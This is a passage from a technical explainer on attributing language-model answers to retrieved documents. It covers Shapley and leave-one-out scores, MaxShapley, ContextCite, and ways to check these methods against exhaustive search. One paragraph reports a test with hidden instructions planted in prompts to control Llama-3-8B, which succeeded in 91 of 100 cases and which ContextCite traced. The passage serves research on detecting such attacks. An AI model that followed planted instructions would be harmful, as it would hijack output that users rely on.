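The error is guaranteed to be at most $\varepsilon$ times $\alpha(4)$, so a small $\varepsilon$ helps only if $\alpha(4)$ is moderate. In the weather example, $\alpha(4)$ is about 398, almost entirely because the two reports overlap. With $\varepsilon = 1/16$, the error bound is about 25, while the true scores are 3 and 1. The algorithm may do much better than this, especially since it measures the noisiest scores directly, but the example shows that overlap between sources weakens the guarantee. The number of evaluations is also independent of the context length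 only if $\alpha(4)$ doesn't grow with the context.

#### How many evaluations it takes

For a fixed chance of success, the number of evaluations is at most proportional to

$$\frac{\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}}{\varepsilon}.$$

Reducing $\varepsilon$ from 0.01 to 0.001 multiplies this number by about 12. In a direct adaptation of Gunn's method, the number would grow roughly with $\log(n)/\varepsilon^2$, where $n$ is the number of sources. The improvement comes from computing the gradient first, which separates the sources before any randomness enters.

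Liaw and colleagues also proved a matching lower bound. It covers algorithms that learn about the model only through its outputs, gradients and higher derivatives along chosen directions. No such algorithm can guarantee this accuracy for every stable function with substantially fewer evaluations, unless there are so few sources that it can remove each one in turn. The proof uses functions with only second-order terms. For these functions, finding the leave-one-out values means finding the diagonal of an unknown matrix when each query reveals only the matrix's product with a chosen vector. An algorithm could still do better by examining the model's internal structure, or by assuming more about the model, for example that only a few sources matter.

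These results describe how the amount of computation grows, and the constants in the proof are large. For $\varepsilon = 1/16$ and 99% confidence, the proof's settings require about 19,500 evaluations. With fewer sources than that, the algorithm as analysed removes each source in turn. Proofs often use generous constants, so far fewer sketches may be enough in practice, but the guarantee is relevant to prompts with tens of thousands of separately scored tokens, not to ten retrieved documents.

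Each sketch also takes more time and memory than an ordinary evaluation because it needs the gradient and several higher derivatives. To compute these, a developer must have the model's weights and be able to change how its attention works, so a service that returns only log-probabilities isn't enough.

#### The test on Llama-3.2-1B

The experiment used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and a single prompt with 12 short news items. The seventh item described a ceramic coating that turns blue when heated, and the question asked for the coating's colour. Removing that item lowered the answer's log-probability far more than removing any other.

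Liaw and colleagues identified the seventh item from its large gradient, measured its effect directly, and kept it in the prompt while they sketched the other 11. They ran 128 trials with eight sketches each. The higher-order terms shrank over the four orders they measured, which is consistent with stability. Their sketches varied less between trials than those from the adaptation of Gunn's method.

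They call the experiment "extremely minimal" and note that removing each of the 12 items may be faster. The experiment also provides little evidence about whether sketching can find influential documents, because the gradient had already picked out the only one that mattered much. A more demanding test would use hundreds of sources, several of them influential, and count the sketches needed to rank them correctly.

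### MaxShapley: a utility with cheap Shapley values

Patel and colleagues designed MaxShapley for search engines that might one day pay publishers for their contributions to an answer. It needs only the question, the sources and the finished answer:

1. A language model splits the answer into key points and merges those that repeat each other.
2. The model rates how well each source supports each key point, from 0 for no support to 1 for complete support.
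3. A short calculation turns these ratings into Shapley values.

One of their questions asks what government position was held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. The two key points in the answer are that Shirley Temple played Corliss Archer and that she served as Chief of Protocol of the United States.

The utility of a set of sources $S$ is

$$U(S) = \sum_j w_j \max_{i \in S} s_{ij},$$

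where $s_{ij}$ is the support that source $i$ gives to key point $j$, and $w_j$ is the weight of that key point. Each key point counts only its best source in the set. In the tests, all key points had equal weight.

#### The sorted scan

By the additivity axiom, one can compute Shapley values for each key point separately and add them up. Suppose that three sources support a key point with ratings of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9. All three together are worth 0.9, the highest rating. The calculation sorts the ratings and divides the range from 0 to 0.9 at each of them:

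| Part of the range | Length | Sources that reach it | Credit to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 0.2 | All three | 0.067 |
| 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.4 | The second and third | 0.2 |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | 0.3 | The third | 0.3 |

The first source gets 0.067, the second 0.067 + 0.2 = 0.267, and the third 0.067 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.567. These add up to 0.9, as the efficiency axiom requires.

To see why these are Shapley values, imagine the sources arriving in random order. The first 0.2 of support goes to whichever source arrives first, and each of the three is equally likely to do so. The next 0.4 goes to whichever of the two stronger sources arrives before the other. Only the strongest source can add the last 0.3. With $m$ sources sorted from lowest to highest rating $s_1, \dots, s_m$, and $s_0 = 0$, the source in place $r$ gets

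$$\phi_r = \sum_{\ell=1}^{r} \frac{s_\ell - s_{\ell-1}}{m - \ell + 1}.$$

Suppose an article about *Kiss and Tell* has support ratings of 1 for the first key point in the Shirley Temple example and 0 for the second, while her biography has ratings of 0.3 and 1 (invented figures). For the first key point, the article gets 0.85 and the biography gets 0.15. For the second, the biography gets 1 and the article gets 0. If the two key points have equal weight, the final scores are 0.425 for the article and 0.575 for the biography.

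With six sources and two key points, the model makes 12 ratings instead of writing and grading an answer for each of the 64 subsets of the sources. Each further source adds only two ratings. The model can also make several ratings in one prompt, for example by rating one source against all the key points at once.

The savings depend on the assumption that a key point is worth only as much as its best source. If two sources each contain half the evidence for a key point, each may be rated 0.3, and the pair also gets 0.3, even if together they fully establish the point. A second independent source confirming the same point also adds nothing to the total. Patel and colleagues describe a variant that rewards confirmation, in which a second fully supporting source could raise a key point's value from 1 to, say, 1.5, but they warn that this would also reward copies of the same article.

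#### Agreement with exact Shapley values and human labels

The main tests used 100 questions each from HotpotQA and MuSiQUE, which both require combining facts from several texts, and 95 from MS MARCO, a dataset of web search questions. Each question came with six sources, and two people labelled which were relevant.

The main baseline, FullShapley, regenerated answers from all 64 subsets, had them graded, and computed exact Shapley values from the grades. The grader could see the reference answer when the dataset had one. Patel and colleagues treat FullShapley as a reference but acknowledge that the grades are unstable.

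The agreement score compares the sources that humans labeled relevant with an equal number of top-ranked sources. It is the number of sources in both groups divided by the number in either. If two sources are relevant and the top two include one of them, the score is 1/3. On MuSiQUE, with GPT-4.1 nano, MaxShapley scored 0.88 and used 5.4% as many tokens as FullShapley. Kernel SHAP needed about 15 times as many tokens as MaxShapley to do as well. On HotpotQA and MS MARCO, MaxShapley agreed with the human labels better than FullShapley did.

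Kendall's tau measures how closely the method's rankings agree with FullShapley's. It is 1 when two rankings are the same, about 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. Agreement was strong on HotpotQA and MuSiQUE, at about 0.5 or higher, but only moderate on MS MARCO. Kernel SHAP needed seven to nine times as many tokens to reach the same agreement on the first two datasets, and four times as many on MS MARCO.

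Accuracy was lower on harder questions. The labelled MuSiQUE questions mostly required two steps of reasoning, while some in the full set of 2,417 required up to five. Average agreement with the dataset's own labels fell on the full set but stayed above 0.70. Agreement also depended on how the answer was split. In a smaller test with 30 questions per dataset, skipping the step that merges repeated key points raised agreement from 0.76 to 0.89 on MuSiQUE but lowered it from 0.78 to 0.73 on MS MARCO.

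#### Why the scores measure support

MaxShapley never removes a source from the prompt of the model that wrote the answer, so its scores can't show whether that model used the source. Patel and colleagues nevertheless describe the scores as each source's contribution to the answer.

In the example about the capital of Germany, MaxShapley would give the document the same high score whether the model took "Berlin" from it or could have answered without it, apart from any randomness in the ratings. Ablation could distinguish these cases. Conversely, MaxShapley should give low ratings to the Wikipedia passages behind the wrong advice about watering cacti, although they influenced the answer.

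Agreement with FullShapley doesn't establish that a method identifies the sources that led to the original answer. FullShapley removes sources and grades the quality of the new answers, so it measures which sources make a good answer possible. The human labels don't measure influence on the original answer either, because they record relevance. Because the prompts included an instruction to rely on the sources, a supporting source was also more likely to be influential, so the tests could not show how much support and influence differ in ordinary use.

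MaxShapley is therefore a corroborative method, even though it uses Shapley values. If every source gets a low rating for a key point, the answer may contain an unsupported claim. Explaining why the model gave the answer still requires ablation, and AttriBoT reduces the computation enough to make this practical on long prompts.

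## Checking scores against exhaustive search

A developer who has measured the utility of all 1,024 subsets of ten documents can check how closely an attribution method's scores approximate exact Shapley values. The developer can also check whether the method's k highest-ranked documents match the exhaustive top-k, the k documents whose joint removal lowers the utility most, found by trying every set of k. Even exact Shapley values often fail to identify this set.

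Nematov and colleagues used both references. They took 100 questions each from BioASQ and Natural Questions. Each question had ten documents: five relevant, four hard negatives (on the same topic but no help in answering) and one irrelevant. Qwen 3B, Mistral 7B and Llama 8B generated the answers. They tested Kernel SHAP, ContextCite, TMC-Shapley and Beta Shapley, each with budgets of 32, 64 and 100 utilities.

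### Agreement with exact Shapley values

Kernel SHAP came closest to the exact scores on both datasets, followed closely by ContextCite. With 100 utilities, both had a Pearson correlation above 0.95 with the exact scores. Kendall's tau, which compares only the order of the documents, was above 0.7 on BioASQ and above 0.6 on Natural Questions. TMC-Shapley did less well, and Beta Shapley and leave-one-out did worst.

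For ten documents, a tau of 0.7 means that about seven of the 45 document pairs are in the wrong order. Nematov and colleagues describe their Pearson figure as a correlation between ranks, but it was probably calculated from the scores, because without ties an average rank correlation of 0.95 over ten documents would imply an average tau of at least 0.8.

One or two large scores can dominate a Pearson correlation. Suppose that the exact values are 40, 10 and eight numbers close to zero, and that a method gets the 40 and the 10 right but puts the other eight documents in random order. Its Pearson correlation is nearly 1, but its Kendall's tau averages about 0.38. The method is good enough for finding the main sources, but not for choosing the three least useful documents to drop.

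Most methods identified the top document well. It matched the top document under exact Shapley values for about four questions in five.

### Agreement with the exhaustive top-k

For a given k, the exhaustive top-k is the set

$$S_k^* = \arg\max_{S \subset D,\ |S| = k} \big[ v(D) - v(D \setminus S) \big].$$

With ten documents there are 45 sets of two, 120 of three, 210 of four and 252 of five. The developer has already measured their utilities among the 1,024, so the search needs no further model calls. For k = 1, the answer is by definition the document with the highest leave-one-out score, so Nematov and colleagues tested k from 2 to 5. They measured precision, the share of a method's top k documents that belong to the exhaustive top-k.

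These results are for Mistral 7B on Natural Questions, with 100 utilities for the sampling methods. The last row shows the average precision of k documents picked at random, which is k/10.

| Method | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| ContextCite | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| TMC-Shapley | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
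| Beta Shapley | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Random choice | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

At k = 5, leave-one-out finds about three of the five documents on average, while a random choice finds two and a half. Leave-one-out's score of 0.57 at k = 2 is lower, but it is a much better result relative to random choice.

Nematov and colleagues note that precision does not always improve as k grows, and suggest that models get distracted by too much text. But the precision of random selection rises with k, so even flat precision is a decline relative to chance. Exact Shapley values are 75% of the way from chance to a perfect score at k = 2, but only 56% at k = 5. Leave-one-out falls from 46% to 22%.

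Random choice is also a weak baseline. If the best pair always consisted of relevant documents, a method that identified the five relevant documents and picked two at random would score 0.40 at k = 2.

The next table shows how precision changes with a larger budget, averaged over the three models and the four values of k. Random choice would average 0.35.

| Method | Natural Questions: 32 | 64 | 100 | BioASQ: 32 | 64 | 100 |
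|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| ContextCite | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| TMC-Shapley | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Beta Shapley | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.66 |

Exact Shapley values average 0.76 on Natural Questions and 0.80 on BioASQ, so Kernel SHAP and ContextCite can improve little beyond 100 utility evaluations. Most of their improvement comes between 32 and 64 evaluations. Leave-one-out averages 0.57 on Natural Questions but 0.69 on BioASQ, where it scores higher with 11 evaluations than Beta Shapley does with 100. Less overlap between the BioASQ documents would explain this, though the experiment doesn't measure overlap.

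A developer who only wants the most influential pair of ten documents can find it exactly without any of these methods, by scoring the full set and then rescoring it with each of the 45 pairs removed. This takes 46 evaluations. Kernel SHAP with 64 evaluations had a precision of 0.77 on the same task for Mistral on Natural Questions. The number of evaluations for direct search grows quickly, to 121 for the most influential three of ten documents and 1,226 for the most influential pair of 50.

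### Why exact Shapley values miss the best set

Suppose documents A and B are duplicates, including either one or both raises the utility by 30, and including document C adds another 10.

| Documents removed | Drop in utility |
|---|---|
| A, or B | 0 |
| C | 10 |
| C and one of the duplicates | 10 |
| A and B | 30 |

The Shapley values are 15 for A, 15 for B and 10 for C. They rank one of the duplicates, A or B, first, although C is the best single document to remove. They correctly identify A and B as the best pair to remove. The leave-one-out scores are 0 for A, 0 for B and 10 for C. These correctly rank C first, but that leaves one of the duplicates out of the top two.

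No ranking could get both the best single document and the best pair right here, because the best pair leaves out the best single document and a ranking's top two always include its top one. When documents overlap, a method that gives each document one score may therefore be unable to reach a precision of 1 at every k, however many utilities it uses.

Nematov and colleagues expected Shapley values to do best because they draw on every subset of documents, averaging each document's contribution across them. The exhaustive top-k, however, depends only on the effect of removing k documents from the full prompt. Nematov and colleagues attribute the remaining misses to dependencies between documents, which they explore in a third experiment with invented facts.

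### Why ContextCite sometimes beats exact Shapley values

With 100 utilities, ContextCite had a precision of 0.82 on Natural Questions for Llama 8B at k = 2, while exact Shapley values had 0.79. This may be because ContextCite approaches the Banzhaf value rather than the Shapley value, and the Banzhaf value gives less credit to documents with several copies.

Suppose three copies of one document together add 30, and documents D and E add 9 and 8 regardless of what else is in the prompt. The best pair to remove is D and E, for a drop of 17, because removing two of the copies changes nothing while the third remains. The best three documents to remove are the copies, for a drop of 30.

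| Score | Each copy | D | E | Precision at k = 2 | Precision at k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 9 | 8 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Shapley | 10 | 9 | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| Banzhaf | 7.5 | 9 | 8 | 1 | 1/3 |

The published results show a faint pattern of this kind. At k = 5, ContextCite was below exact Shapley values for every model on both datasets, by 0.025 on average. At k = 2, the average difference was close to zero. But the three models answered the same questions, so these comparisons aren't independent.

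The other explanation is chance. Nematov and colleagues give no error bars, but we can estimate them roughly. If each of a method's two picks is right with probability 0.8, the average precision over 100 questions has a standard error of about 0.03, so a measured 0.80 is compatible with a true value between roughly 0.75 and 0.85.

Comparing two methods on the same questions is more precise, because both methods score the same on many questions. Suppose ContextCite and the exact values differ on 20 of the 100 questions, each time by one document out of two. A gap of 0.03 then means that ContextCite scores higher on 13 of these questions and lower on seven. Twenty tosses of a fair coin give a split at least that uneven about a quarter of the time. The gap of 0.23 between exact Shapley values and leave-one-out for Mistral is far too large to be chance. These experiments can distinguish the regression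 methods from leave-one-out, but they can't rank Kernel SHAP, ContextCite and exact Shapley values against each other.

### Measuring the size of the drop

Precision counts documents and ignores how much each one matters. If the best pair lowers the log-probability by 20.0 and a method's pair lowers it by 19.9, the method may still have a precision of 0.5, or even 0. Cohen-Wang and colleagues measure the effect itself with the top-k log-probability drop,

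$$\log P(R \mid Q, D) - \log P(R \mid Q, D \setminus T_k),$$

where $T_k$ contains the k sources that the method scores highest. A larger drop is better, and the exhaustive top-k gives the largest drop possible. In the example with two duplicates, Shapley values have a drop of 0 at k = 1 and 30 at k = 2, while leave-one-out has 10 both times. Dividing by the largest possible drop gives a share between 0 and 1, as long as the method's own drop is not negative. This share is easier to compare between questions.

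The metric doesn't require an exhaustive search, so it also works for long prompts. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested it with Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini on up to 1,000 examples each from HotpotQA, the CNN DailyMail news summaries and TyDi QA, which asks questions about whole Wikipedia articles. They removed the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences. With only 32 ablations, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, attention, gradients and text similarity in every test. Leave-one-out needs about five times as many model calls as ContextCite on TyDi QA, where contexts average 166 sentences.

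In another test by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, ContextCite found more influential sentences than Kernel SHAP, especially with few ablations, whereas Kernel SHAP was slightly ahead in most document experiments. The difference may come from context length. With ten documents, the subsets Kernel SHAP draws most often, which keep or remove only one document, are still informative. With 100 sentences, about one draw in five keeps or removes only one sentence and provides little information about the other 99. ContextCite removes about half the sentences in every ablation, so each ablation provides evidence about all of them.

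### The linear datamodeling score

The top-k drop tests only the top of a ranking. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests all the scores at once, by checking whether they predict the effects of random ablations. *TRAK* (2023) introduced it for training data, where each test requires training a model on a subset of the examples. For a prompt, the steps are:

1. Draw random subsets of the sources.
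2. For each subset, measure the probability of the target answer.
3. For each subset, add up the scores of the sources it contains. This sum is the prediction.
4. Compute the Spearman correlation, the correlation between ranks, of the predictions with the measured probabilities.

An LDS of 1 means the scores rank all the subsets correctly. LDS depends only on ranks, so it is the same for probabilities and log-probabilities, and multiplying the scores by a positive constant doesn't change it.

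For the two duplicates and document C, the predictions are:

| Documents kept | Measured utility | Sum of Shapley values | Sum of leave-one-out scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| A, or B | 30 | 15 | 0 |
| A and B | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| C and one of the duplicates | 40 | 25 | 10 |
| All three | 40 | 40 | 10 |

Over all eight subsets, the LDS is 0.81 for the Shapley values and 0.57 for leave-one-out. The Shapley values score below 1 because they wrongly predict that the two duplicates together are worth more than C with one duplicate.

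In tests by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, ContextCite also had a higher LDS than the other methods, again with as few as 32 ablations, and more ablations raised it further. They suggest that a developer can also compute the LDS for a single answer, using a few ablations kept out of the fit, to decide whether to trust the scores. They expect the linear model to fail mainly when many sources contain the same information.

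A low LDS doesn't show what went wrong, because it tests only sums of individual scores. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out that different utilities can have the same individual scores and therefore the same summed predictions. If A and B were unrelated documents worth 15 each, they would have the same Shapley values as the duplicates, but the LDS would be 1 instead of 0.81. A model that includes interactions between documents could predict both cases correctly, but an LDS computed from its individual scores wouldn't reflect this advantage.

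### Why these tests favour removal-based methods

Each of these metrics measures how the answer's probability changes when sources are removed, which is also how the methods compute their scores. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call leave-one-out an oracle for the top-k drop at k = 1, because no method can beat it there. The LDS similarly favours ContextCite, which fits a linear model to random ablations and is then tested on predicting the effects of more ablations of the same kind.

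This overlap is reasonable if the developer wants to know what removing text would do. It is a problem if the developer takes the result as proof that a method finds the text the model used, because deletion can also shift the positions of the remaining text and leave an odd-looking prompt. Any resulting change in probability affects both the score and the test.

In *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025) found that attention weights and integrated gradients did well on tests that remove or keep the highest-scoring tokens. But these methods were of little help in telling whether an answer came from the context or from the model's memory.

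### Tests in which the source is known

An independent test needs cases where the experimenter knows the source of the answer without removing any passages. Sun and colleagues give the model two passages with different false answers. For a question about where the football club Newport County has its headquarters, one passage gives Ankara and the other gives Calgary, while the model's own answer is Newport. If the model answers "Calgary", it must have taken the name from the second passage.

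One study tested five models with up to seven billion parameters on four datasets, and checked whether the highest-scoring tokens came mainly from the passage the model had used. The best method was MechLight, which uses the attention head that contributes most to favoring the chosen answer over its rival. Token ablation was second best, but no method worked in every case.

Passage position also affected the results. In longer contexts, token ablation and integrated gradients favoured the later passage, and the two attention-based methods favoured the earlier one. These biases remained when Sun and colleagues swapped the passages. Their ablation replaced one token at a time and scored only the first token of the answer, so removing whole documents may work better. A developer can run the same experiment on whole documents by writing pairs that contradict each other.

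Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Laws of Context Allocation*, tested whole documents. Each prompt contained two documents that supplied different correct answers, along with filler documents. They used AUC to measure how well a method separated the answer documents from the filler. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen answer document scores higher than a randomly chosen filler document, so random scoring would give about 0.5.

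Simple text matching did well only when the filler documents came from unrelated questions. In prompts with 24 documents and this kind of filler, BM25, a standard keyword score, and the similarity between question and document both had an AUC close to 1, while leave-one-out had 0.83. In prompts with three documents, where the filler was on the same topic but did not contain the answer, BM25 fell to 0.44 and text similarity to 0.48, while leave-one-out had 0.88. A useful test set therefore needs hard negatives, meaning on-topic documents without the answer, like the four per question in the experiments on BioASQ and Natural Questions.

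In another test, Liu, Wang and colleagues used filler that repeated some of the answers, and measured what share of the designed answers each method's top documents covered together. Leave-one-out covered 79%, 14 percentage points more than a random ranking. ContextCite beat random by about 11 points, and BM25 did no better than random. Leave-one-out does well here partly because a document that repeats an answer counts as much as the original, which is not the case with exhaustive top-k precision.

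A method that only looks for support could also do well on this test, because the model may not have used every document that contains an answer. When the model wrote its own answers, up to 37% of the filler documents appeared to have been used. Liu, Wang and colleagues note that these are not necessarily false positives, because filler may affect how the model words its answer.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on prompts with hidden instructions planted to control what Llama-3-8B wrote. The attack succeeded in 91 of 100 prompts, and ContextCite gave the planted text the highest score in 90 of them. But text that determines the whole answer is unusually easy to find, so this result is weak evidence that a method can rank ordinary documents.

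Exact copies are the hardest case, because no removal test can show which copy the model read. *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) separates this question from two others that are easily confused with it. Masking one passage shows whether the answer needs that passage, and masking every copy shows whether the answer depends on the fact.

They also ran ContextCite with 128 ablations on long documents in which they had marked every place that states the required fact. The marked passage had an average rank of 2.7 when the fact appeared only once and 13.0 when it was repeated elsewhere in the prompt. With repetition, the passage's score also fell to about a third, but all the copies together scored about as much as a single passage did without copies. The sample was small (24 facts with copies and 44 without), and the scores were unstable, with a rank correlation of only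 0.46 between runs with 64 and 128 ablations. Some of the low ranks may therefore be noise.

To find out which of two copies a model reads, a developer can make them differ in a harmless detail and see which version the model repeats. For example, one weather report could give a temperature of 21 degrees and the other 23. This identifies the source of the number, but the model may have drawn on both reports for the rest of the answer.

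### A checking procedure

The following procedure is for a system that retrieves about ten documents per question and can score a target answer under any prompt.

1. Collect 50 to 100 real questions with the documents the retriever returned. Keep the near misses, because they are the hard negatives.
2. Fix the utility, the prompt and the order of the documents, and measure all 1,024 subsets for each question. At half a second per evaluation, 100 questions take about 14 hours on one machine.
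3. Compute the exact score that the method is meant to approximate, such as the Shapley or Banzhaf value. Then run the method on the stored utilities with different budgets and random seeds.
4. Find the exhaustive top-k for the values of k that matter in the product. Report precision next to k/10, along with the share of the largest possible drop, and include leave-one-out as a baseline.
5. To compare two methods, compute their difference on each question, then draw questions at random with replacement a thousand times and average the differences each time. If the middle 95% of these averages includes zero, the test has not separated the methods.
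6. Add some questions with invented facts, each placed in one known document, and check how often that document ranks first.

Step 6 needs a control, because a document might rank first even without the planted fact, for instance because of its position. Khan and Bhuyan, studying citations, ran the same context with and without the planted text and subtracted one citation rate from the other. The same subtraction works for scores. If the chosen document ranks first in 90% of prompts with the planted fact and in 15% without it (made-up figures), the planted fact accounts for 75 of the 90 percentage points.

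With 50 documents, measuring every subset is impossible, but the top-k drop and the LDS still work. The developer can compare the drop from removing a method's top five documents with the drop from removing five random documents or another method's top five. This shows which method is better, but not how far the best one is from the top-k that exhaustive search would find.

Once the system is running, the developer can hold out about 20 random subsets for an answer and compute the LDS on them. With so few subsets, scores with no predictive value would still produce an LDS above 0.23 or below −0.23 about a third of the time, so only a high value is reassuring for a single answer. Averages over many answers are more reliable.

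Another check needs less computation, just one extra evaluation. The developer removes all the top-scoring documents together and compares the drop in $v$ with $v(D) - v(\varnothing)$, the combined effect of all the documents. If the combined effect is large but the drop is small, the remaining documents can still supply most of the answer, and the top-scoring documents don't include all of the answer's sources.

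## Reading scores when documents overlap or depend on each other

In their third experiment, Nematov and colleagues tested how attribution methods handle three kinds of dependency between documents. Redundant documents repeat the same fact. Complementary documents each supply a separate part of the answer. Synergistic documents are useful only together, for example when one identifies a person and another gives a fact about that person.

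### The experiment with invented facts

Nematov and colleagues built 20 questions of each kind, with documents about invented places and people so that the models could not answer from memory. Chatbots helped write them, and the researchers checked them by hand. In the runs they plotted, each prompt began with the two useful documents (A and B), followed by eight unhelpful ones. Mistral 7B answered each question twice, the second time with A and B swapped.

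| Relation | Question | Document A | Document B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | What is the traditional greeting in Blimpton? | People touch elbows and say "Flurp be with you" | The same greeting in other words |
| Complementarity | What two functions does the Dream-Weaver's Loom perform? | It turns dreams into tapestries | It stitches memories into the fabric |
| Synergy | What is the salary of the most popular actor on Aethelon? | Lyra Vael is the most popular actor | Lyra Vael earns about 50 million Credits per project |

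The duplicate that came first got the higher score. In the complementary case, every method ranked both useful documents at the top. For the two-step question, every method scored the document that states the salary much higher than the one that links the actor to the question, regardless of their order.

The first two findings and the effect of swapping each come from one plotted question and one model. Only the synergy result is averaged across questions. Nematov and colleagues normalised each question's scores before averaging them, and the answer document scored well above the others on all three of their models.

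### Similar scores for different relations

The Suvsambil example with two weather reports shows why scores alone can't identify the relation. In that example, the answer has a log-probability of −40 without documents 1 and 3 and −1 with both. Document 2 never matters. Only the values for one useful document on its own need to change:

| Relation | v, document 1 only | v, document 3 only | Shapley values | Leave-one-out scores | Interaction |
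|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | −2 | −4 | 20.5 and 18.5 | 3 and 1 | −35 |
| Complementary | −20 | −21 | 20 and 19 | 20 and 19 | 0 |
| Synergistic | −40 | −40 | 19.5 and 19.5 | 39 and 39 | 39 |

The Shapley values are nearly the same in all three rows. The last column is the interaction between the two documents,

$$v(\{1,3\}) - v(\{1\}) - v(\{3\}) + v(\varnothing),$$

which is what the pair adds together minus what the two documents add separately. It is negative for redundant documents, zero for complementary ones and positive for synergistic ones.

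Shapley values alone cannot distinguish complementary documents from duplicates. Nematov and colleagues write that the same is true of utility values, but document 1 alone has a utility of −2 in one case and −20 in the other. Leave-one-out scores also separate the cases. When only two documents matter, each leave-one-out score equals the Shapley value plus half the interaction, so a score far below the Shapley value indicates redundancy and a score far above it indicates synergy.

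The paper's plots seem to follow this pattern. Judging by their scales, the highest leave-one-out score for the greeting was about 10 and the highest Shapley value was about 40, with document A first. The corresponding figures were about 40 and 60 for the loom, and about 80 and 70 for the salary.

A rough check for interactions among ten documents needs only 12 evaluations, 11 for leave-one-out and one for the empty set. The developer adds up the leave-one-out scores and subtracts the total gain, $v(D) - v(\varnothing)$. In the table this gives 4 − 39 = −35, 39 − 39 = 0 and 78 − 39 = 39, which match the interactions exactly. With more than two useful documents, the result combines all the interactions, so a redundant pair can cancel out a synergistic one.

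### Why the first duplicate scored higher

Nematov and colleagues call the advantage of the first duplicate a position bias. The Shapley formula shows more precisely where it came from. For any two documents $i$ and $j$, the gap between their scores is

$$\phi_i - \phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\})\big].$$

Every prompt in this sum contains exactly one of the two documents. In the experiment, the pair filled the first two places, so deleting one puts the other first, whatever their original order. The prompts are therefore the same in both orders, so swapping the documents can't change the gap as long as the target answer stays the same. This also applies to leave-one-out scores and Banzhaf values.

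But the target answer did change with the order of the documents. With document A first, Mistral wrote that the greeting "is touching elbows while saying" the phrase, as A does. With B first, it used B's wording, "the elbow-touch greeting, accompanied by the standard phrase". Mistral copied whichever document came first. The scores correctly showed that this document had more influence on the wording, but they don't show that the model relied on it more for the fact.

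A developer who cares only about the fact can score just the words that both documents share, here "Flurp be with you". Developers can also treat the duplicates as one document, always removing them together, and report a single score for the pair.

In the complementary example, document B begins "It also has the ability", where "it" refers to the loom in document A. Removing A therefore makes B harder to interpret, so the pair is partly synergistic. Documents used to test complementarity should each make sense alone.

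### Whether linking documents are undervalued

In their talk slides, Nematov and colleagues conclude that the methods "under-value" documents needed for synthesis. They expected an ideal method to score both documents in a two-step question highly. But if neither document had any value alone, as their definition of synergy requires, the two documents' Shapley values would have been equal by symmetry, as the last row of the table above shows.

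The scores were unequal, so the documents must have had unequal effects on the answer's probability. When only two documents matter, the gap between their scores reduces to $v(\{B\}) - v(\{A\})$, which is how much more likely the answer is with document B alone than with document A alone. Leave-one-out and Banzhaf give the same gap.

In the salary question, a large gap between the two documents' scores is easy to explain. The model answered that the most popular actor, Lyra Vael, earns approximately 50 million Credits per major project. Document A contains only the name. Document B contains the name and the salary, and also calls Vael one of the highest earners, so a model that sees B without A can guess that the question is about Vael. Suppose the answer has a log-probability of −40 with neither document, −36 with only A, −5 with only B and −1 with both. The Shapley values are then 4 for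 A and 35 for B, and the interaction is zero, so the pair isn't synergistic by this utility.

Teacher forcing makes the gap larger. Once the procedure has inserted "Lyra Vael" into the answer, the model no longer needs document A to identify whose salary to give. Removing A can make the name less likely, but has little effect on the probability of the words that follow.

A harder question doesn't fully solve the problem. Another of the synergy examples asks for the weather in the capital of Suvsambil. One document says that the capital is Savrak, one that Savrak is sunny, and one that Tentak is cloudy. Without the first document, a model that guesses between the two cities is right half the time. Halving the probability lowers the log-probability by only 0.69, far less than the effect of removing a document that supplies a long phrase the model couldn't otherwise guess. A document can therefore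 be essential for choosing correctly between two options but have little effect on the answer's log-likelihood.

The problem therefore comes mostly from the utility and the test questions. Suppose the utility were the chance of a correct answer and the Tentak document always stayed in the prompt. The utility would be 0 without the Savrak weather report, 0.5 with the report but not the linking document, and 1 with both. The linking document's Shapley value would then be 0.25 out of 1. MaxShapley can give the linking document more credit because a linking fact, such as Shirley Temple's role as Corliss Archer, counts as a separate key point, but its scores measure a document's support for the answer rather than its influence on it.

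A developer can check whether a method undervalues a linking document by running the model with only the answer document and the unhelpful ones. If the target answer is still likely, a low score for the linking document is correct.

### Interaction scores for more than two documents

With more than two useful documents, the interaction of a pair can depend on what else is in the prompt. For a set $S$ of other documents it is

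$$\Delta_{ij}(S) = v(S \cup \{i,j\}) - v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\}) + v(S).$$

The Shapley interaction index averages this over all such sets, with the same weights as in the formula for the gap:

$$I_{ij} = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\,\Delta_{ij}(S).$$

Conventions differ between papers. *MultiSHAP* (2025) applies the index to image patches paired with words and divides it by two. *Revisiting RAG Retrievers* (2026) measures interactions between retrievers instead of documents and reverses the sign, so positive values mean redundancy.

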